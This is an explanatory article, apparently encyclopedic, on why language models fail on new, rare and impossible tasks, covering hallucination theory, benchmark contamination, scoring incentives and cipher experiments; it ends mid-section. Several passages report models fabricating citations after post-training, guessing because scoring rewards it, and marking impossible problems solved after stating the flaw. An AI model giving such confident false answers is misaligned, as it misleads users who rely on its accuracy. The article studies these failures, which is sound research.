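# How language models fail on novel situations, rare tasks and problems that have no answer

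## How language models produce answers, and what counts as novel, rare or impossible

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and so do programs that write software or search the web for people. The models' prose is almost always fluent, even when the reasoning in it is unsound. This mismatch is clearest when the situation is new, when few people have written about the task, or when the right reply is that nobody can know the answer or do what was asked.

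### Predicting the next word

The unit of prediction is the token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives a simple case: after "The capital of Germany is", the model should predict "Berlin". More exactly, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step:

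p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Models acquire these probabilities in pretraining. Developers run the model over a very large body of text, and at each position an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make the token that actually came next more probable. The penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. A model that gave "Berlin" 90% gets a penalty of about 0.1, and one that gave it 1% gets about 4.6. When a string recurs often in the training text, the model minimizes its average penalty by matching the frequencies of the tokens that follow it. If "Berlin" followed 97 times out of 100, the best prediction gives it 97%. The title of *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) refers to these frequencies.

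Most prompts longer than a few words appear nowhere in the training text, so the model cannot match the frequency of what followed them. It has to extend patterns from similar text instead, and its answer depends on what that text contained. This is why it matters whether the training data contains a precedent, which is text that shows someone doing the same task or a close variant of it.

Truth affects pretraining only indirectly because, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes, the training text doesn't label statements as true or false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that pretraining "optimizes plausibility, not correctness". The distinction hardly matters for capital cities, because the true statement is also the common one. But if the training text never mentions a person's birthday,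 any date is a plausible continuation, though nearly all of them are wrong.

### What post-training adds

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but is an unreliable assistant because it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training teaches it to reply. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on worked examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Real systems have more stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a model with public training data, covers pretraining, then a shorter stage called "midtraining", then separate courses of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning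 for an ordinary assistant and for a reasoning version.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models new abilities or mostly brings out abilities they gained in earlier training. This matters especially for rare tasks, because if reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities, it cannot make up for what the training text lacked.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning brings out abilities the base model already has. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied only the first two tokens of each reply (a full stop with two line breaks, then "Okay") and let the base model Olmo-3-7B write the rest. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers traced the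 effect to the midtraining data, where "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples. They then replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and retrained the model. With "Chicken" as the forced opening, accuracy rose from 2.4% to 37.2%, about what "Okay" achieved in the same model.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 tries at each problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once. With that many tries, some right answers could be luck, so this is limited evidence that the base model already had the ability to solve them. A further 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, which the paper describes as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

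*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the dispute has no general answer because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the base model. If some of the model's attempts are already complete solutions, rewards make them common. If the model can do every step separately but never combines them, there may be no success to reward. In Qu's experiments on synthetic tasks with three small models, some models that executed every step reliably still failed to improve, while a modest number of worked combinations beforehand made large gains possible. If the model can't do the steps, it probably needs more instruction before rewards can help. This seems the most useful way to frame the question, though the models in all three papers are small by 2026 standards, and Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of progress in leading systems to post-training.

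### Reasoning models and agents

A plain model starts its answer with the first token it writes. A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before it answers. Bengio and colleagues compare the two on a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. The plain model answered "sugar cube" and explained line by line how it fits, in prose smooth enough that a reader could miss the error. The reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settled on a coffee bean.

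A model's intermediate steps are predicted tokens too, and they can go wrong in the same ways as any others. But they let the model try a candidate answer and drop it.

An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a file editor, a web browser or a code interpreter. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Bengio and colleagues call it "scaffolding". When an agent runs its own code and receives an error message, it gets outside correction that a plain model never receives. A test score therefore applies to a model in a particular harness, and the same model may do better or worse in another.

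### New situations, rare tasks and questions with no answer

Suppose a town replaces the traffic lights at one crossing with coloured flags, under rules its council wrote last week. Green means stop, red means go, and when both roads show red the heavier vehicle crosses first. A driver tells a language model the rules, describes the flags and the vehicles, and asks who may go. This situation is new because no training text describes such a crossing, but the question contains everything needed to answer it.

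A task can be rare without being new. For example, someone might ask a model to convert a hand-knitting pattern into settings for a knitting machine discontinued in 1974. People have done this for half a century and there is a right answer, but perhaps only a few dozen pages explain how.

A user might ask how far the foot of a 3-metre ladder is from the wall it leans against, given that the ladder reaches a windowsill 4 metres up. The ladder is too short to reach the sill, so the question rests on a flawed premise, a stated assumption that is false or contradicts the rest of the problem. The right reply is a rejection, which declares the problem impossible. If the user had left out the height of the sill, the right reply would be an abstention, which withholds an answer because information is missing.

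How new or rare a task is for a model is a matter of degree, and it depends on the training text, not on what people find unusual. Changing the names in a well-known puzzle does not make it new. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) counts a training example as a duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item. By that criterion the flag crossing has no duplicate, although ordinary traffic rules are a partial and misleading guide to it. Outsiders can rarely check for duplicates directly, because most developers keep their training data private. Experimenters therefore invent games or languages, or alter familiar problems.

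Whether a problem is impossible does not depend on how rare it is. Ladder problems, for example, are common in school mathematics, and their familiarity makes an impossible version easy to get wrong.

### Three ways of failing

A model can give a wrong reply because it can't carry out the steps. It loses count of the rows while converting the knitting pattern, or it lacks an operation the machine needs. More examples, a calculator or a better harness may help.

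A model can also correctly follow the steps for a more familiar problem instead of the one it was given. At the flag crossing, it sends the driver with the green flag across, as if the flags were traffic lights. This kind of wrong answer is often easy to recognize, because it matches the right answer to the familiar problem.

A model can also answer a problem that has no answer. For the impossible ladder, Pythagoras' theorem gives 3² − 4² = −7, and no real distance has a negative square. A reply that swaps the two lengths gets √7, or about 2.65 metres, which looks reasonable. This failure overlaps with the previous one here, because the calculation is correct for a 4-metre ladder that reaches 3 metres up. But it can also occur on its own. A model may work out that a problem is impossible and still give a number, in which case better arithmetic would not help.

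A test that records only whether answers are right or wrong cannot distinguish these causes. That takes extra measurements, such as testing each step separately, as Qu proposes, or comparing wrong answers with those a familiar shortcut would give.

### Declining an impossible task and declining a harmful one

Developers also train models to refuse some requests that they may well be able to answer, such as a request for instructions to make a poison, because the answer could cause harm. The research literature often uses one word for both this behaviour and declining a question that has no answer. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey, defines abstention as "the refusal to answer a query" and includes refusals because of potential harm. That breadth suits a survey, but it distorts any count of how often models recognise an impossible task, because refusing to discuss poisons is no evidence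 that a model can spot a ladder that is too short. Abstention in the narrower sense excludes refusals over harm and covers only questions that have no answer or whose answer the model doesn't know.

Some evidence suggests that the distinction also exists inside models. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) separates three grounds for withholding an answer: a problem in the query, a gap in the model's knowledge, and human values. For each ground, it identifies a direction in the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. Adding that direction made the model abstain more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. But a change along one direction also affected abstention on the other grounds, so the behaviours are distinct but not independent.

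Graders must also decide which replies count as declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of unanswerable questions, accepts "I don't know", strong expressions of uncertainty and replies that point out what is wrong with the question. It does not accept a direct answer without such caveats.

### Matched pairs

A model that called every problem impossible would score perfectly on a set of impossible problems but be useless. Researchers therefore use matched pairs, two nearly identical test items that differ only in the feature under study. The problem with the 3-metre ladder, for example, is paired with one in which a 5-metre ladder reaches the same sill with its foot 3 metres from the wall. The second problem is solvable, so rejecting it counts as a false alarm.

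Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, used 30 such pairs from mechanics. They scored the two halves of each pair separately and also compared models on only those pairs whose valid version the models had solved. That comparison matters because a model that cannot do the mechanics has no fair chance to detect a contradiction in it. The same design works for testing familiarity, by pairing a famous puzzle with a slightly altered version.

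### Why a high score does not show reasoning

Many tests are public, and models train on text from the public web, so test questions or answers can end up in a model's training data. This is called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways it happens: training collections include the test files themselves, blog posts and teaching materials repeat the problems, fine-tuning sets include similar questions, and some developers add test items on purpose to rank higher on a leaderboard.

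SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real repairs to open-source software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reproduced original repairs, or exact details of the task descriptions, from memory. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description never specified. GPT-5.2's chain of thought still mentioned the parameter and roughly which release of the software had introduced it.

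Reworded copies of test questions are harder to find in training data than exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for examples that pose the same problem in other words. They found at least one for every item in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the items they checked from CodeForces, a programming contest site. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. The researchers then trained models on reworded items from MuSR, a reasoning test, at about the rate they estimated for natural duplicates. Scores rose by 10 to 11 percentage points on MuSR items left out of the training. In a related experiment with heavier exposure, scores on a comparable test did not rise, which suggests that the models had learned the style of one test more than a general skill. This evidence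 is weak, though, because the model scored near chance on the comparable test to begin with.

A ten-point gain from contamination can reorder a leaderboard, but it does not explain a score of 90%. The sceptical paper *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that contamination can rarely be ruled out, not that every high score is contaminated. Low scores can also be misleading. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, including checks that rejected correct solutions. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the new tasks were broken too.

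Contamination can't easily explain a proof of an open conjecture, because the training text can't contain a proof that nobody has found. By late 2026 models had helped to prove famous open conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that specialists in computer-checked proof certified that proof as correct. Yet in October 2026 Yang and Wang found that some recent models marked impossible mechanics problems as solved, usually after stating the flaw in the same reply, although other models in the test rejected every impossible problem. A general inability to reason fits badly with both the proofs and the replies in which a model states a contradiction and then ignores it. However, a proof that a mathematician guided and a computer checked line by line is poor evidence of what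 a model will do alone with a single prompt that contains a false premise.

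## Mathematical results on rare facts and the incentive to guess

Researchers call plausible falsehoods, such as an invented birthday, hallucinations. The best-known mathematical account of them is a paper by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, who did the work at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. OpenAI released a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. The four researchers argue that pretraining produces errors on facts that are rarely repeated in the training text, even if that text contains no mistakes. They also argue that these errors survive later training because most tests give no credit for "I don't know".

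### From writing text to judging it

A model that writes only valid text must in effect be able to tell valid text from invalid. Kalai and colleagues turn this idea into an inequality by using the language model to classify texts as valid or invalid. They take a finite set of plausible texts and split it into valid texts V and errors E. The model gives each text x a probability p̂(x). The training text follows a distribution p, which gives every error zero probability.

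They then imagine a quiz with the question "Is this valid?" Half of its items come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. The model's verdict is "valid" if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set, and "error" otherwise. For any model,

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model produces an error when it writes.
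- err_iiv is the share of quiz items that it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ compares two totals for the texts above the threshold: the probability the model gives them and the probability they have in the training distribution. It is the absolute difference between the two.

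The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgement separately. Each error above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The other kind is a valid text at or below the threshold. If such texts are common in the training distribution, the model must also put a lot of probability at or below the threshold, because its total there differs from the training distribution's by at most δ. The valid texts there have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, since each has at most 1/|E|, and the rest goes to errors.

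Suppose the set contains 365 statements, each giving a different date for one person's birthday, and a model with no information gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as an error. This is correct for the 364 false dates but incorrect for the true one, which makes up half the quiz, so err_iiv is 1/2. No text is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the actual rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%. If the model had memorized the date, err_iiv would be 0 and the inequality would give no useful bound.

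The *Nature* paper proves the same result for replies to prompts. The ratio then becomes the largest number of valid replies to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong replies to any prompt.

### Why ordinary pretraining keeps δ small

δ is a measure of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. δ is a weak version of this because it compares the model with the training text at only one threshold. A model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of 0 without having learned anything.

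Pretraining tends to shrink δ because, when δ is large, a simple adjustment reduces the model's average penalty. Suppose the texts above the threshold make up 60% of the training distribution, but the model gives them a total probability of 70%, so δ is 0.1. The adjustment multiplies the probabilities of these texts by a factor s slightly below 1, then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the average penalty at s = 1 has magnitude δ. As long as δ is not zero, a small adjustment of this kind lowers the penalty, so training has not reached a local minimum.

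This assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. The available measurements are consistent with it. OpenAI's preprint reproduces plots showing that GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

### Facts that appear only once

To get a number from the inequality, one needs an estimate of err_iiv. For facts that follow no pattern, the estimate comes from a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 12 of them are the only one of their species in the catch. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 12%, because each of those 12 would have belonged to a new species if it had been caught last.

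Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this estimate to language models. The *Nature* paper extends their result to prompts and abstentions. In its model of "arbitrary facts", each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. A prompt is a singleton if exactly one of the N training examples answers it. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%,

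err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

min|E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any prompt. The 2 is the number of valid replies to each prompt, which are the correct answer and "I don't know". The term with N allows for chance in a finite sample. The error rate assumes that prompts appear as often as they do in the training data.

The central step of the proof, which Kalai and colleagues call the "key trick", is that training cannot depend on answers missing from the training data. Those answers can therefore be treated as if they were drawn at random after training ends, so any model classifies them correctly as valid or invalid half the time on average. This makes 2·err_iiv at least roughly the probability of encountering a prompt whose answer is missing from the training data, which the singleton rate estimates.

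Each birthday has 364 possible wrong dates. If the singleton rate (sr) is 0.2 and there are 100 million training examples (N), the bound is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ, or about 0.18 − δ. With 1 million examples, the sampling term grows from 0.0146 to 0.118, and the bound falls to about 0.08 − δ. Below roughly 330,000 examples, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. The paper's summary, that models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays if 20% appear once, is therefore an approximation for large samples and small δ. A smaller sample weakens the guarantee, but the actual error rate could still be close to 20%. The paper also describes a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most sr + 13/√N, so no proof could raise the bound much for large N.

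In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often facts recurred in training data. They began with very simple models that predict each item in a film record from the item before it. As the share of facts appearing only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This slope below 1 is consistent with the theorem because calibration also got worse.

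They then fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by roughly 40%, with little change in accuracy on prompted questions. The repetition made the model overconfident about facts it had learned and so less likely to produce new ones. In two GPT-2 models, the reduction was only 8–10% and came from repeating examples early in training instead. These experiments support the predicted direction of the effect, but the models were far smaller than those in current use.

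Language models also hallucinate about facts that are not rare. They are notorious for inventing references, yet few real references should appear only once in the training text, because authors list their publications in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause here is a poor model, meaning one that stores or represents the information badly even though the training text contains it.

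### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know", however unsure the model is. For example, guessing a person's birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average.

Kalai and colleagues found this kind of grading in nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined. The exception, WildBench, rates replies out of ten. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some factual errors, so a guess may still score better than an abstention.

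On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, although it made more than three times as many errors. Developers use accuracy scores to choose data, training methods and finished models, and the paper argues that this selection causes hallucinations to persist.

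### Answering only above a stated confidence

The proposed remedy is to tell the model how wrong answers count. The instructions name a confidence threshold t, and the model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). For a model with confidence c, the expected score from answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

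which is positive exactly when c is greater than t.

At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. If a model is 80% confident, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70% confidence the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. OpenAI's preprint misprints this penalty as 2, which would reward answering at any confidence above two thirds. The *Nature* version has 3, and calls tests that state their scoring in this way "open rubric" evaluations.

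In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA and four leading models of the time to test whether a scoring rule would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answers twice and then checks whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. The table gives average scores per question with and without the safeguard.

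| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | With check | Penalty of 1, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, scoring stated | With check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced errors but also removed some correct answers, so it lowered every model's score under ordinary accuracy scoring. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised every score. The check would also have helped under a hidden penalty (GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.28). The advantage of stating the scoring rule is that a model can also be told when to guess. When the instructions said there was no penalty, a version of the check that picked the better of the two answers slightly improved accuracy for all four models.

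Stating the penalty also helped without the check, most of all for Grok 4, but the models remained overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

This experiment shows which technique a scoring rule would favour, but the researchers trained no models, so it does not show that training or selecting models under the rule would make them more reliable. SimpleQA also contains only questions that have answers. Other researchers have trained models on unanswerable problems.

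### Rules, new situations and impossible problems

The singleton bound applies to facts that can't be worked out from rules. Kalai and Vempala contrast these with systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, which a model can work out even if the training text never states them. They find "no statistical reason" for pretraining to cause hallucinations about systematic facts. Converting a knitting pattern for an obscure machine may require some arbitrary facts about the machine that appear on one page, but the task is mostly following rules, and the theorem sets no minimum error rate for that part.

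The more general inequality does cover such tasks, but it is of little use without a value for err_iiv, which could be close to zero if the model has learned the rule. Results on letter counting, for example, vary by model. OpenAI's preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one. If the two models had similar training data, as the preprint assumes, the rarity of the question cannot explain the difference.

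The theorems don't cover new situations either, because the version with prompts assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training examples. The preprint lists "distribution shift", a mismatch between the two, among the causes of error. Its example is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which a model may get wrong because the training data rarely contains it. The preprint proves nothing about how many errors such a mismatch causes, or what kind, so the theorems don't predict what a model will do at a crossing with unfamiliar flags.

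The scoring argument has a similar gap for impossible problems. Its proof assumes that some answer other than an abstention earns the point, which is false for the ladder that is too short if the test gives credit for rejecting the problem. A model might still answer because nearly all the problems in its training had solutions and it learned to produce one every time. That is plausible, but the theorem does not establish that habits carry over from one kind of problem to another in this way.

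### Avoiding errors by saying less

Both lower bounds subtract δ, so they are informative only for models that are close to calibrated. In the birthday example, suppose the training text always gives the date but the model always writes "I don't know". The model never makes an error, but its δ is 1 because it puts all its probability on a reply that the training text never contains. The lower bound on its error rate is therefore no higher than zero. OpenAI concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A database of questions and answers combined with a calculator would not hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else.

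Claims that hallucination is inevitable for every model usually rest on a different setting. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, use a diagonal argument. They list all models and all inputs, then define the true answer to each input as something other than the reply of the model at the same position in the list, so every model is wrong on at least one input. They also note that no program can decide for every computer program whether it will eventually stop. But their proof about stopping allows only the answers yes and no, so it does not apply to a model that may abstain. Neither argument shows how often a model will err on the questions people actually ask.

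Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, assume, as Kalai and Vempala did, that true statements are very rare among all possible ones and that all statements absent from the training data are equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, a model that produces new statements will almost certainly produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

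The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true suits birthdays but not science, where existing knowledge makes some guesses much better than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that a model could discover almost nothing under this assumption. They replace it with a "frontier" of candidate statements, each with a probability between α and β of being true. The expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations on the frontier lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has an even chance of being true, the model makes one discovery for each hallucination on average.

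They tested this by fine-tuning two open models to name materials with given properties. A "discovery" meant recovering the exact formula of a material that had entered a database after the models' training data ended. Raising the share of training examples whose combination of chemical elements appeared only once led to more discoveries in both models. In a further test of one model, on unseen materials from the same period as the training examples, discoveries and hallucinations rose together. So rare examples can be useful when the domain has structure to learn from, and removing them to prevent hallucinations would also reduce discoveries.

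Another line of theory finds a related trade-off without assuming calibration. It treats the set of all valid texts as an unknown "language" from a known list of candidates. An algorithm receives more and more examples from that language and must produce new ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for any countable list of candidates, some algorithm eventually produces only valid new texts, but their algorithm does so by covering less and less of the language.

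Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether an algorithm could eventually produce only valid texts and also cover every valid text it had not yet received. They proved that for most lists of candidate languages, no generator in a large class that includes next-token predictors can do both. Both are possible for every countable list if the algorithm also receives examples labelled as invalid. They suggest that post-training feedback may be important because it can supply such examples. These results apply as the number of examples grows without limit, so they give no error rate for any actual model.

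### Whether scoring is really the cause

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that rewards for guessing cannot explain hallucinations, because a language model can only generate text and never chooses between answering and withholding an answer. But "I don't know" is also text, and training can make it more or less likely. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions under ordinary instructions and only 1.5% when told that there was no penalty for errors. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that guessing is the only behaviour available to a model, whether or not declining counts as a choice.

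A more serious problem is that the *Nature* paper shows what scoring rewards, but not that those rewards caused existing models to behave as they do. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) looked for evidence of this using 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The study compared twelve versions of openly available models at different stages of training, with predictions registered in advance. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for sources sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points.

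This fits the hypothesis that training rewards answers that look well supported. But Naboulsi also predicted that fabrication would rise most on the questions where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it did not. Instruction-following could produce the same results, since a model trained to comply may supply citations whenever a user asks for them, whether or not it knows any. Naboulsi concludes that the incentive explanation is possible but unproven, and that settling it would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

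## How often a task appears in training text, and how well models do it

The theorems on rare facts set no minimum error rate for tasks that follow a rule. Someone who knows how to decode a simple cipher can decode any message in it, however odd, and a language model that had fully learned the rule could do the same. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024, first released in 2023) tested whether models behave this way. They reasoned that models spend most of their training predicting text, so the statistics of text should affect how well they do everything else.

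They predicted that accuracy would depend on three probabilities, even for tasks with exactly one right answer:

- Task probability is how often the training text shows someone doing the task.
- Output probability is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text.
- Input probability is how likely the text in the question is.

The experiments covered 11 tasks, including reversing a list of words, counting, sorting, multiplying, decoding ciphers and recalling birthdays. The five models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. The researchers asked the models for each answer without giving them tools or telling them to work step by step.

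The experiments used sentences of three levels of probability as the correct outputs. The likely ones were ordinary news sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" Swapping in unexpected words made less likely sentences, and shuffling the words in those made very unlikely ones. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences from a cipher but only 13% of the unlikely ones. When reversing a list of words, it was correct 97% of the time if the answer was a likely sentence and 53% if it was an unlikely one.

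Input probability had little or no effect on most tasks. The clear exception was recalling the birthdays of public figures, where all five models did much better with names that are common in text. A birthday can't be worked out from a name, so this result agrees with the theory of facts that appear only once.

### A cipher worked by hand

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of two, "stay" becomes "uvca" and "slay" becomes "unca". Decoding "unca" means moving each letter back two places: u to s, n to l, c to a and a to y. The steps are the same for "uvca", even though "stay" is a more common word than "slay".

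For a program that predicts text, it can make a difference. McCoy and colleagues treat decoding as a search for the most probable output given the input, and apply Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right is the probability that a candidate answer would produce this coded text. The second is how common the candidate is. In a perfect decoder, the first factor is 1 for "slay" and 0 for "stay", so the second has no influence on the answer.

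Suppose the model applies the cipher slightly unreliably, giving "unca" a probability of 0.90 if the original word was "slay" and 0.05 if it was "stay". Suppose also that "stay" is 30 times as common in text. Multiplying each probability by the word's relative frequency gives 0.90 × 1 = 0.90 for "slay" and 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 for "stay", so the model wrongly picks "stay". With the same noise, it would decode "uvca" correctly almost every time, because the products would be 27 for "stay" and 0.05 for "slay". Favouring the more common word corrects errors when that word is the answer but causes them otherwise.

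The models' actual errors fit this account. The researchers took likely sentences, changed one word in each to make it less likely but still grammatical, and encoded the results. When asked to decode them, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the original, likelier sentence more often than the correct one. In one case, GPT-4 decoded "their names were chanted" as "their names were changed". When a model can hardly decode a cipher at all, only the second factor can guide its answer. For example, given a biographical sentence in a cipher with a shift of 10, GPT-4 replied with "To be or not to be".

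### Common and rare versions of one task

A shift cipher has 25 possible shifts, which all use the same rule. In C4, a large collection of web text, the most common are 1, 3 and 13. A shift of one is the simplest example for a tutorial, Julius Caesar used three, and internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. GPT-4 decoded at least 50% of messages with each of these shifts, but less than 3% with any other shift. Difficulty can't explain this pattern, because a shift of two takes fewer steps than a shift of three. Claude 3 handled some rare shifts, though it too did best at 13.

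Other pairs of tasks gave similar results. All five models were better at forming acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters. They were also better at sorting words in alphabetical order than in reverse alphabetical order, a task the researchers estimate is about 150 times rarer in web text. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 calculated (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, far more reliably than (7/5)x + 31.

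The most fine-grained comparison used Pig Latin, a code that moves the opening consonants of a word to its end and adds "ay". Its versions differ only in how they treat words that start with a vowel. A search of the Pile, another text collection, found 68 mentions of the version that adds "way" to such words, 46 of the "ay" version, 26 of "yay", 8 of "hay" and none of "say". In four of the five models, accuracy at writing Pig Latin varied significantly with the version, broadly in line with these counts.

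McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models cannot do the hard ones. They note informally that a version of GPT-4 that could run code was much better at decoding shift ciphers, since a short program decodes any shift equally well.

### What changes when models write out their steps

A model can also apply the rule one letter at a time by writing out its reasoning. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy tested this in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), using seven-letter strings that ranged from common words to nonsense, at all 25 shifts. When GPT-4 answered directly, it scored zero on most shifts. When given a worked example that decoded one letter per line, it averaged 32%. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic.

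The researchers used logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. Three influences on GPT-4's accuracy stood out:

- Likely words were easier. Depending on the probability of the answer, accuracy ranged from 26% to 70%.
- Shifts that are common in web text were easier, which the researchers attribute to memorization.
- Shifts that need more steps were harder. A shift of n takes n steps backward or 26 − n steps forward, whichever is smaller, and each step adds a chance of error.

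GPT-4 also confused shifting letters forward with shifting them backward. When the shift was 20, for example, it often moved letters as if the shift were 6. At a shift of 13, this mistake doesn't affect the answer, because both directions lead to the same letter. The spike in accuracy at 13 may be partly due to this symmetry as well as to memorization.

The written steps show where a model's bias towards likely words causes errors. If the steps give the letters S, T, A and Z, the answer should be "STAZ", but a model may write "STAY". The table shows how often GPT-4's steps and final answers were right for 100 likely and 100 unlikely words with a shift of four.

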